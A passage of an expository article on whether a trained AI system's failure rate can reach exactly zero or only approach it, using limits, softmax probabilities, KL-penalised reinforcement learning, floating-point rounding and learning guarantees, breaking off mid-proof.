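# Limits and attained values: whether a learned system's failure rate can reach zero or only approach it

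## Limits, attained values and failure rates

The failure rate of a system is the probability that it breaks a stated safety requirement on one use, given a stated distribution of inputs. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers usually try to lower its failure rate by training it further. They find failures, adjust the system's internal numbers (its parameters) and measure again. Whether this process can bring the rate to zero or only closer to it matters because people use such systems so often. With a rate of zero, the system would never fail however long people used it, but even a rate of one in a billion leads to an average of one failure per billion uses.

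In the nineteenth century, mathematicians developed exact terms to distinguish approaching a value from attaining it, mainly through the work of Bernard Bolzano and Karl Weierstrass. Those terms fit trained systems well in some respects and badly in others, mostly because computers are finite.

### Convergence

A sequence is an endless list of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Picture a developer who trains one system after another, each with more data or more computing than the last, and let aₙ be the failure rate of the nth. The university textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* has the standard definition, often called the ε-N definition. The sequence converges to a number a if

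for every ε > 0 there is a positive integer N such that |aₙ − a| < ε for every n ≥ N,

or, in symbols, ∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀n ≥ N: |aₙ − a| < ε. The number a is then the limit of the sequence. In words: name any margin of error, however small, and from some position onwards every term lies within that margin of a.

Tall and Vinner (1981), in *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics*, reprint a school textbook's account of limits as a game of challenge and response, played on the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The challenger asks for a position after which every term is zero to the first fifty decimal places. The responder can name the 167th term, and can name a later one if the challenger raises fifty to five hundred. No single position meets every possible challenge, because no term of the sequence is zero. A computer printing the terms will still soon print zeros, because the terms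 drop below the smallest number it can handle, so a printed zero is weak evidence of a zero in the sequence.

The order of the quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", matters in the definition of a limit. ε comes first, so N may depend on it. Suppose the limit is zero and we swap them, so that a single N has to work for every ε: ∃N ∀ε > 0 ∀n ≥ N: |aₙ| < ε. Then each term from the Nth onwards has to be smaller in size than every positive number, so it must be zero. The swapped condition therefore requires the sequence to equal zero from some position on, which is much stronger than convergence to zero. In the original order, the terms can stay positive for ever, since no single ε excludes all the positive numbers.

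The definition also allows a term to equal the limit, though many learners believe it does not. When Tall and Vinner showed four students a sequence whose odd-numbered terms equalled the limit while the even-numbered ones only approached it, the students insisted that they were looking at two sequences. The belief can persist even after much teaching. In *Conceptions of student teachers on the limit concept*, Ableitinger, Götz and Steinbauer collected written statements from 59 trainee mathematics teachers in Austria, and counted the idea that a sequence cannot reach or exceed its limit 13 times before a course on such ideas and 8 times after it. It is the same mistake to conclude that a failure rate never becomes zero because it tends to zero.

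To converge, a sequence has to come within the margin and stay there, as *The definition of convergence*, a teaching page from the University of Birmingham, states explicitly. A training run whose failure rate dips very low and then climbs back has not converged to the low value.

For functions there is a companion, the ε-δ definition: f(x) has the limit L as x approaches p if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε whenever 0 < |x − p| < δ. The condition leaves out the point p itself, so whether f(p) equals L is again a separate matter. (Learning theory, the mathematics of what one can infer from samples, uses the same two letters quite differently, with ε for the failure rate that a guarantee still allows and δ for the chance that the training sample was too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold.)

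### Four sequences of failure rates

The table gives the failure rates of systems built by four imaginary developers. The first developer's nth system has a failure rate of 1/n. The second developer's rates are the same through the 49th system and zero from the 50th on. The third developer's rate is 0.01 + 1/n, and the fourth's is 1/n rounded down to the nearest thousandth.

| n | 1/n | Zero from the 50th term | 0.01 + 1/n | Whole thousandths |
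|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.100 |
| 49 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 0.0304 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 1,001 | 0.000999 | 0 | 0.010999 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.010001 | 0 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First term equal to the limit | none | 50th | none | 1,001st |

For 1/n, any N above 1/ε works for a given margin ε. If the margin is one in a million, the 1,000,001st system and all later ones meet it, but none of them has a failure rate of zero. For the second developer, N = 50 works for every margin, which is the swapped condition described above.

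The third developer's failure rate falls at every step, forever, but no position in the sequence works for ε = 0.01, because more training of the same kind will never bring the rate down to one failure in a hundred. The rate's limit is above zero, and such a limit is called a floor.

The first two developers have identical records for 49 systems, so nobody who has seen only those records can tell which of the two sequences they belong to. A finite number of terms never determines a limit, because the definition places no condition on the terms before N.

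The fourth sequence comes from simple counting. Suppose a system can receive M different inputs, all equally likely, and always responds to the same input in the same way. If it fails on k of them, its failure rate is k/M. Its failure rate is therefore always a multiple of 1/M (here M is 1,000), and a sequence of such rates can converge to zero only if every term is zero from some point on. To prove this, let the rates aₙ converge to zero, with M fixed. Taking ε = 1/M in the definition of a limit gives an N such that aₙ < 1/M for every n ≥ N. The only non-negative multiple of 1/M below 1/M is zero, so aₙ = 0 for every n ≥ N. If the inputs are not equally likely, the same argument works with the probability of the rarest input in place of 1/M.

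This proof applies to digital systems because they have finitely many inputs, but it does little to settle whether their failure rates can reach zero or only approach it. A language model that reads 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. If all of them are equally likely, the proof forces the failure rate to be zero only once it has fallen below one in 10⁴⁷⁰, and the steps between possible rates are far too small to notice at any rate a person could hope to measure. The proof also requires M to stay the same from one system to the next and the responses to be fixed. A system that chooses its outputs partly at random may fail on a given input with a probability of 0.3 or 0.0003, so its overall failure rate need not be a multiple of 1/M.

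Measured rates are coarser because M is the number of tests, so 1,000 tests can only give a whole number of thousandths. The first developer's millionth system has a true failure rate of one in a million, and a run of 1,000 independent tests on it will show no failures about 999 times in 1,000. The developer will then record a rate of zero, although every true rate in the sequence is above zero.

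### When a best value exists

The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, the largest number that no member of the set is below. A minimum is a member of the set that no other member is below. A minimum is always the infimum, but a set can have an infimum and no minimum. For example, the infimum of the rates 1/n is zero, because none of them is below zero and some are below any given positive number, such as 0.001. They have no minimum, because each rate is followed by a smaller one. The third developer's rates also have no minimum, and their infimum is 0.01.

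In those examples the infimum and the limit coincide, as they do for every decreasing sequence that has a limit. They can differ when a sequence rises as well as falls. For example, one copy of a system saved during training might have a failure rate of exactly zero, after which the rate rises and settles towards 0.05. The limit is then 0.05 but the minimum is zero, and a developer who somehow knew which copy had the zero rate could keep it. Any finite collection of systems, such as all those actually built, has a minimum failure rate. An infimum without a minimum is possible only with infinitely many candidates, such as all the systems a method could produce if its parameters could take any real value.

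A sufficient condition for a minimum to exist is the one in the extreme value theorem: a continuous function on a non-empty, closed and bounded set of numbers attains a minimum there, and a maximum too. A function is continuous if it carries limits to limits, so that f(xₙ) converges to f(x) whenever xₙ converges to x. A set is bounded if it fits between two finite numbers, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Jiří Lebl proves the theorem for intervals in *Extreme and intermediate value theorems*, a section of the textbook *Basic Analysis I* (2026), and each condition does one job in the proof:

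1. Choose points x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on whose values f(xₙ) converge to the infimum. The points themselves may jump about.
2. Because the set is bounded, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem lets us pick out some of the points, in order, so that the chosen ones converge to a point x.
3. Because the set is closed, x belongs to it.
4. Because f is continuous, f(x) is the limit of the values at the chosen points, which is the infimum. So f attains it at x.

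The conclusion can fail if a condition is removed. *Extreme and intermediate value theorems* gives the example of 1/x for x strictly between 0 and 1. The values get arbitrarily close to 1 as x approaches 1, but the function never equals 1 because x = 1 is not in the set.

For trained systems, the more interesting problem is an unbounded set of parameter values. Suppose a system has a single parameter w, which can be any number from zero upwards, and its failure rate is e⁻ʷ. The rate falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it, so the infimum is zero and there is no minimum. If the developer caps w at 20, the extreme value theorem guarantees that a minimum exists, but not that it is zero. Here the minimum is e⁻²⁰, or about two failures in a billion.

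*Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* extends the theorem from intervals to all non-empty compact (closed and bounded) sets of real numbers, including finite sets. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a given design has only finitely many settings, and one of them must have the lowest failure rate whether or not the rate varies continuously. Continuity matters when settings can take any real value in a range. For example, if the failure rate is x for each setting x above 0 and up to 1, but 1 at x = 0, then its infimum is zero but it has no minimum, even though the set of settings is closed and bounded. Such jumps are common in software, because moving a threshold past a frequent input abruptly changes the result for that input.

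### Three claims about a failure rate

Write R for the failure rate, p(x) for the probability of the input x, and q(x) for the probability that the system fails when it receives x. Then

R = Σ p(x) q(x),

with the sum running over all possible inputs (for a continuous range of inputs, an integral replaces the sum). The requirement enters through q. It is often a safety property, a requirement that a stated bad thing never happens, such as a controller opening a valve while the pressure is too high. The distribution enters through p. Change either one and R may change too, with the system exactly as it was. That is why "a failure rate of zero" is an unfinished phrase until someone adds for which requirement and on which inputs. Once they have, a system with R exactly equal to zero is fault-free in that stated sense.

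"The rate tends to zero" describes a sequence of systems, and it can be true even if none of them is fault-free, as the first developer's record shows. "The rate is zero" describes a single system, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked. "The rate is known to be zero" means that the rate is zero and that someone has grounds for ruling out every positive rate, even one in 10²⁰.

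Three claims need to be distinguished: that failure rates tend to zero over a sequence of systems, that one system's rate is zero, and that its rate is known to be zero. The third implies the second, but no other implication holds among them. A fault-free system may be followed by a worse one, so a single rate of zero does not imply that the sequence tends to zero. A system may also be fault-free without anyone being able to know it. If a developer's tests can detect only rates above one in a million, they cannot distinguish the second developer's 50th system from one that fails once in a billion uses.

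### Averages, worst inputs and probability zero

R is an average over inputs, so it can tend to zero while the system still fails with certainty on the worst input. Suppose a controller reads the position x of a dial, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its nth version fails exactly when x is less than 1/n. The failure rate is 1/n, which tends to zero, but every version fails at x = 0. Under uniform convergence, which is a stronger condition, the probability of failure on the worst input also tends to zero. Math3ma's *On Constructing Functions, Part 3* describes a sequence of continuous functions that goes to zero on average (measured by the area under the graph) but not uniformly, so the gap does not depend on the sharp edge at 1/n.

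In the dial example, every position except 0 eventually becomes safe and stays safe. A failure rate can also approach zero without any position becoming permanently safe. The lecture notes *Math 103* (2018), from Dartmouth College, describe the typewriter sequence, which is easily adapted to a controller's failures. Version 1 fails at every position. Versions 2 and 3 fail on the left and right halves of the dial, versions 4 to 7 on one quarter each, the next eight on one eighth each, and so on. The failure rate starts 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and continues towards zero, but each round of versions covers the whole dial, so every position fails again in every round. A developer who kept repairing one region and breaking another, gradually smaller one would produce this record, which would look excellent if judged only by the average failure rate.

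If the set of inputs is fixed and finite, the overall failure rate R limits the chance of failure q(x) on each input. Since p(x)q(x) is one term of the sum that makes up R, q(x) can be no larger than R/p(x). If R tends to zero and every input keeps its positive probability, then q(x) tends to zero for every input, including the worst one. But the bound is of little use for rare inputs. If an input turns up once in a billion uses, the system could fail on it every time and still have an overall failure rate of one in a billion. R also applies only when inputs are drawn from p, and someone searching for an input that makes the system fail doesn't draw them that way.

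If a controller fails only at x = 0, R is exactly zero, because the chance that the dial stops at one exact point of a continuous range is zero. The dial can still stop there, so failure has probability zero but is possible. Similarly, if a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability of getting heads every time is zero, although no rule excludes it. With only a million tosses, the probability of all heads is about one in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰, which is extremely small but positive.

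When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in it. If every outcome has a positive probability, an event has probability zero only when it contains no outcomes, which makes it impossible. Actual machines have finitely many possible outcomes. A dial reading stored in 64 bits, for example, has at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. If these are equally likely, the reading 0 has a probability of roughly one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a controller that fails at that reading has a failure rate above zero.

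The condition that each outcome has a positive probability is easy to break in practice. Suppose a developer defines the failure rate over a distribution of English questions, and the system violates its safety requirement whenever a question is in Portuguese. The set of possible questions is finite and R is exactly zero, but only because the distribution gives Portuguese questions zero probability. The system will still fail for any user who writes in Portuguese.

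## Theory of training: why the best value can lie out of reach

Developers rarely train a system on its failure rate directly, because for many systems that rate stays flat over small changes in the parameters and then jumps, which gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. They instead lower a loss, a smooth measure of how badly the system does on the training data. Often, the most common losses can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. Whether the failure rate can still reach zero depends mainly on how the finished system picks its outputs.

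### One weight

Take a system with a single weight w that answers a single question, where one answer is safe and the other unsafe. It gives the unsafe answer with probability 1/(1 + eʷ), so a larger weight makes it safer. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which comes to

L(w) = log(1 + e⁻ʷ).

Like e⁻ʷ, the earlier example of a failure rate with no minimum, this loss falls towards zero as w grows without ever reaching it.

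Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weight w moves downhill continuously, at a speed equal to the steepness of the loss. Suppose w = 0 at time 0.

1. The slope of L is −1/(1 + eʷ), so dw/dt = 1/(1 + eʷ).
2. Rearranging gives (1 + eʷ) dw = dt, and integrating both sides gives w + eʷ = t + 1.
3. When t is large, eʷ is far larger than w, so eʷ is close to t and w is close to log t.
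4. The loss is then close to e⁻ʷ, and so to 1/t.

At t = 100 the weight is 4.57 and the loss 0.0103. At t = 10,000 they are 9.21 and 0.0001, and at t = 1,000,000 they are 13.8 and 0.000001. Each hundredfold increase in training time adds about 4.6 to the weight and divides the loss by about 100.

If the system samples its answer at random according to its probabilities, its failure rate also falls like 1/t and never reaches zero. If it instead always gives the more probable answer, with the same training and the same weight, its failure rate is zero as soon as w is positive, which happens immediately on this path.

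### Separable data

The same thing happens with many weights and many examples. A dataset with two classes is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the input features is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. If we flip the sign of every feature vector in the second class, some vector w\* satisfies w\*·xₙ > 0 for every example xₙ. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues studied losses of the form Σ ℓ(w·xₙ) in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), where ℓ is a positive function that decreases towards zero, such as ℓ(u) = log(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

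They prove that no finite w minimises such a loss by taking the gradient's product with w\*, which is Σ ℓ′(w·xₙ)(w\*·xₙ). Each term is a negative number times a positive one, so the sum is negative at every finite w. The gradient is therefore never zero at a finite w, as it would have to be at a minimum.

For losses with an exponential tail and a small enough constant step, Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent gives

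w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts steps and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The length of w grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t, as with one weight. The margin approaches its best value much more slowly, with a gap of order 1/log t. Halving the loss takes about twice as many steps, but halving the margin gap means squaring the number of steps.

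They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. After 2,000 passes through the data, the network classified every training picture correctly. Over the next 2,000 passes, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003 and the last layer's weights kept growing. So the training error had attained zero, while the loss was only approaching it. The error on pictures held back from training was about 8.9% after both 2,000 and 4,000 passes. Zero error on the training set is common and does not imply zero error on other data.

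Later work found much faster ways to lower the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, let the steps grow as the gradient shrank, and cut the margin gap from order 1/log t to order log t/√t for the exponential loss. Axiotis and Sviridenko (2023), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data*, proved that the loss falls exponentially on separable data when the steps are inversely proportional to the loss. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, showed that a constant step of 1/ε reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log(1/ε). According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025), large adaptive steps can make the loss arbitrarily small within 1/γ² steps, where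 γ is the margin, so the number of steps need not grow as the target loss shrinks.

However fast the training is, the loss stays above zero because it has no minimum. In the one-weight system, the slope at w = 0 is −1/2, so a single step of size 100 takes the weight to 50 and the loss to about 2 × 10⁻²². A bigger step would give a smaller loss, but no finite step would bring it to zero.

Developers can give the loss a minimum at finite weights by adding a penalty on large weights. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) analyses this case. Suppose the one-weight system's loss gains a term 0.0005w². The total is lowest where 0.001w = 1/(1 + eʷ), at w ≈ 5.2, where the system samples the unsafe answer about once in 190 uses. Training can now reach the best value, but the failure rate there stays above zero.

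Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found a far lower floor of the same kind in small networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The margin, which they defined as the gap between the right answer's score and the combined score of the others, stopped growing near 18.4, where the probability of a wrong answer is about one in a hundred million. This limit comes from a constant that the popular training algorithm Adam adds to a denominator. The constant is 10⁻⁸ by default, and the natural log of 10⁸ is about 18.4. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

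### Softmax

Most classifiers and language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the possible outputs have scores z₁, z₂ and so on, output i gets the probability

exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every output gets a positive probability. When there are only two outputs and their scores differ by w, this is the same as the one-weight system.

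A language model applies the softmax once per token, and in exact arithmetic the softmax gives every token a positive probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. A model that samples from the full softmax can therefore produce any text that can be written with its vocabulary, on any prompt. If at least one of those texts would break the safety requirement, the failure rate is above zero for every finite setting of the parameters. The rate can be extremely small, and it is smaller still if a failure requires a longer run of unlikely tokens.

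### Reward training with a penalty

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. To preserve what the model already does well, many developers penalise departures from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

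Fix a prompt. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof of what the maximum looks like.

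1. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two parts of J combine into −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. Let Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) and π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities π\*(y) add up to one.
3. In terms of π\*, the objective is J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).
4. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero if π = π\* and negative otherwise. So π\* is the only maximum.

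The best distribution is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). The exponential is never zero, so every response the reference model could give remains possible.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, which helps to explain it. Apart from a constant, the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) is r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). As π(y) shrinks towards zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the derivative grows without bound. So for any response with a finite reward, however low, raising its probability slightly from zero reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward.

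Some researchers want this property. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses it to prove that a model cannot collapse onto a few outputs. But the penalty preserves rare failures along with harmless variety.

### The running example

Suppose the reference model fails on 1% of uses, every failing response earns a reward 5 lower than every acceptable one, and β = 0.5. The formula divides the odds of failure by exp(5/0.5) = e¹⁰, which is about 22,026. The odds start at 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, and end at about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. The trained system therefore fails about once in 2.2 million uses.

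| β | Failure rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.25 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 |

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result for a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for others. If the reference model's probability of a correct response is strictly between 0 and 1, the probability at the objective's maximum is higher but still below 1 for every β > 0. Unlike the loss in the one-weight system, this objective has a maximum, but a system that reaches it still fails sometimes.

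The failure rate depends heavily on the form of the penalty. Developers can swap the two distributions and penalise KL(π₀‖π) instead. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum for this version too, and this optimum also gives some probability to every response that the reference model allows. In the running example, its failure rate is about 9 in 10,000, roughly 2,000 times higher than with the original penalty.

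The example also assumes that the reward never misses a failure. If one in a thousand of the reference model's failures earned the same reward as an acceptable response, training would not reduce those failures. The failure rate at β = 0.5 would be about 1.06 in 100,000, or 23 times the rate with a reward that misses nothing, and lowering β would only bring it towards a floor of about 1.01 in 100,000. A flaw in the reward can thus leave many more failures than the penalty does.

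Within this theory, the example's failure rate would be zero if the reference model gave every failing response zero probability, which a softmax model with finite scores cannot do. It would also be zero if failing responses had a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to forbidding them, as output filters and masks try to do. Lowering β does not bring the rate to zero as long as β stays positive. The remaining options are to remove or change the penalty, or to change how the system draws its responses.

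### Dropping the penalty

With β = 0, training maximizes only the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if responses are either valid or invalid, every distribution that gives only valid responses has the highest possible reward. A failure rate of zero is therefore optimal, and infinitely many distributions have it. A model that always gives the same valid response scores as well as one that gives thousands of different valid responses.

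A softmax model can only approach the best reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that, without a penalty, training by the exact gradient shrinks the gap to the best reward at a rate of order 1/t and no faster. Similarly, if the one-weight system learns from a reward of 1 for the safe answer, its weight grows like log t and its failure rate falls like 1/t.

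Adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, makes training converge exponentially fast. Mei and colleagues proved this for finite tables of situations and actions, and *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the result to some problems with continuous ones. But the bonus works like a KL penalty whose reference model treats all outputs as equally likely, so the distribution that training approaches gives every output, including failures, a positive probability. The failure rate therefore converges quickly to a value above zero, whereas without the bonus it approaches zero slowly.

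Dymetman also describes the limit of the penalised optimum π\* as β tends to zero. This limit, π₁, is the reference model restricted to valid responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. As β shrinks, the probability of any set of responses under π\* approaches its probability under π₁. Yet KL(π\*‖π₁) is infinite for every β > 0, so π\* gets no closer to π₁ by that measure, because some invalid responses have positive probability under π\* and zero probability under π₁.

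Some developers drop the KL penalty. In tests on three small language models, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* found that models trained this way often lost much of the mathematical skill they had acquired earlier. It proposes penalising only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses. At the optimum, correct responses then have a total probability of exactly 1, so this objective does not build in a failure rate above zero, although the softmax still does.

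### Rounding, truncation and random numbers

Computers round numbers when they calculate the softmax, which can turn a small positive failure rate into a real zero. Standard software first subtracts the highest score from every score, so the top output contributes e⁰ = 1 and an output whose score is lower by g contributes e⁻ᵍ. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, e⁻ᵍ rounds to zero when g is above about 104, or above about 88 if the hardware discards the very smallest numbers. In 16-bit half precision, the limit is about 17. Without rounding, an output 17 points behind the top would appear about once in 24 million uses, often enough to matter in a popular product.

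In the running example, whether rounding brings the failure rate to zero would depend on how the failure probability is spread across responses. Suppose the system picks a whole response in one draw from half-precision probabilities. A single failing response with a probability of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ would still have a nonzero probability after rounding, but if a hundred failing responses shared that probability equally, each would round to zero.

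A computed loss of zero is much weaker evidence. To compute the loss, the software adds the small contributions of the wrong answers to 1, and if they are too small to change the stored sum, the loss comes out as exactly zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this problem Softmax Collapse. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and only 5.5 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. At a margin of 5.5, the model still gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about 0.4%, so a developer could see a loss of zero from a system that, when sampled, fails about once in 250 uses.

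The false zero can also disrupt training. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) shows that the signal to raise the right answer's score vanishes while the signals to lower the wrong answers' scores remain. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a signal that returns after a stretch of tiny gradients can cause a huge step. In one experiment by Barron and colleagues, a network's accuracy on new examples climbed to 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margin reached the threshold. With a loss function that avoids the rounding, accuracy rose to 85%.

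Developers can also set token probabilities to exactly zero on purpose. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability is at least p. Both methods give every other token a probability of zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. If the model made a single choice between an acceptable response and a failing one, with the running example's probabilities, top-p sampling with p = 0.99 would remove the failure completely.

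But truncation removes tokens because they are improbable, whether or not they are unsafe, and a rare text may consist of fairly common tokens. If each of seven tokens has a probability of 1/8, the whole text has a probability of one in 2.1 million, close to the running example's failure rate. At most eight tokens can have a probability of 1/8 or more, so top-k sampling with k = 8 or higher never removes any of the seven. If truncation keeps a failing token, rescaling makes that token more likely than before. Truncation is also optional. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* switched off both kinds in its tests on small language models.

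Random numbers on a computer have finite precision too. Suppose a sampler draws one of 2²⁴ equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and each output is assigned a stretch of that range whose length equals its probability. A stretch shorter than 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, may contain none of the numbers, in which case the sampler never chooses that output. If it contains one, the sampler chooses the output more often than the model's probability implies. If the failure in the running example occupied a single stretch, that stretch would contain seven or eight of the numbers, so the actual failure rate would be 4.2 or 4.8 in ten million.

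### Quadratic and exact penalties

Developers can also write the safety requirement into the loss as a penalty on failures. The shape of the penalty matters as much as its size. Let f be the failure probability, from 0 to 1, and suppose failures help with the task, so the task's loss is −f. A quadratic penalty adds (μ/2)f² to this loss, and a linear one adds μf. The table shows the value of f that minimises each total.

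| Penalty weight μ | Best f, quadratic penalty | Best f, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |

For μ of 1 or more, the quadratic penalty gives f = 1/μ, which approaches zero as μ grows but never reaches it. Near f = 0 the quadratic penalty is almost flat, so a tiny violation adds less to the penalty than it gains on the task. The linear penalty has a slope of μ from the start, so once μ is above 1, any violation adds more to the penalty than it gains. Mathematicians call a penalty exact if a finite weight is enough to satisfy the requirement completely. That weight has to exceed the largest possible task gain per unit of violation, which developers seldom know in advance.

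The reward in the running example is linear, since each unit of failure probability reduces it by 5. The best failure rate stays above zero only because the KL penalty opposes the reward with a slope that becomes infinite at zero. If the penalty were instead (β/2)(f − 0.01)², it would still discourage departures from the reference rate of 1%, but its slope at f = 0 would have a magnitude of only 0.005. That is far smaller than the reward's slope of 5, so the best failure rate would be exactly zero. A softmax model could still only approach this optimum, but a system whose output function can produce exact zeros could attain it.

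### The zero-volume argument

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that training cannot find an exactly safe system because such systems take up no volume in the space of possible parameters, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area and a dart thrown at random hits it with probability zero. Yao claims that this is true of ReLU networks, a common type built from piecewise linear functions, and that a typical training path never reaches their safe settings.

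The proof defines a safety margin for each setting of the parameters and counts a setting as safe if its margin is at least some required amount. According to the proof, an unsafe setting lies arbitrarily close to every safe one, but the margin also changes continuously with the parameters. If the margin is continuous, any setting with more than the required margin is surrounded by a region of safe settings with positive volume. In the one-weight system with the top-choice rule, all positive weights are safe, which is half of the line. Even if there were unsafe settings arbitrarily close to every safe one, that would not be enough for the proof, because the unsafe settings could take up no volume, just as fractions take up no length even though every interval contains them.

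Yao also sampled 50,000 simple linear systems at random and found that 0.372% of them had a hazard probability below 0.01. This suggests that systems safe to within 1% are rare in this family, but finding 186 of them by random sampling does not suggest that they occupy zero volume. The theorem about training paths assumes that the safe set is thin, on the grounds that many constraints must hold at once. Equations do tend to confine solutions to thin sets, but many safety requirements are inequalities, such as "the unsafe answer's score is lower than the safe one's", and these usually leave whole regions. The theorem's conclusion does hold in exact arithmetic for a system that samples from a full softmax, in a stronger form and for a reason unrelated to volume. The softmax gives every output a positive probability, so no finite setting is exactly safe if some output is unsafe.

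Even if the safe set had no volume, training could still reach it, because gradient descent does not pick weights at random. Suppose a model has three weights and the loss w₁² + w₂². The best settings form a line in three-dimensional space. This line has no volume and is thin enough to meet Yao's assumption, and a generic path would miss it. But the gradient is (2w₁, 2w₂, 0), so gradient descent moves directly toward the line, and one step of size 1/2 lands exactly on it from any starting point. Smaller constant steps would approach the line without reaching it.

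Volume is the wrong measure for a network stored on a real computer. Such a network has only finitely many possible settings, and any finite set of points has zero volume. If zero volume meant that training could never find a safe system, it would also mean that training could never find an unsafe one.

Counting settings or behaviours makes more sense, and Yao does this too. If only one yes-or-no function of m input bits is safe, it is one of 2 to the power 2ᵐ possible functions. But most safety requirements allow far more than one behaviour, and training can find very rare functions. Barron and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31. This task has 961 possible questions and about 10¹⁴³³ possible tables of answers, only one of which is right. With the corrected loss, accuracy on questions left out of training was 100% in all five runs, to the nearest whole percent. Random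 sampling of answer tables would practically never come close to that accuracy.

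## Learning guarantees that allow a small error rate

The small networks that learned to add modulo 31 also correctly answered the questions left out of their training. Learning theory studies when a developer can count on that. Its standard guarantee keeps the failure rate below any tolerance above zero that the developer chooses.

### The guarantee for a finite set of rules

Suppose a developer wants a filter that labels each request to a system as safe or unsafe. The developer has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and m training requests with correct labels. The requests come independently from the distribution that the filter will face in use. The developer picks any rule that labels all m of them correctly. According to *Lecture-06*, course notes from the Indian Institute of Science, this rule has a failure rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

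m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here |H| is the number of rules, ε is the error tolerance, and δ is the guarantee failure probability. Learning theorists call such a guarantee probably approximately correct, or PAC: "probably" because of δ and "approximately" because of ε. The slides *pac learning*, from the University of Edinburgh, have a short proof:

1. Call a rule bad if its failure rate is above ε. A bad rule labels a random request correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
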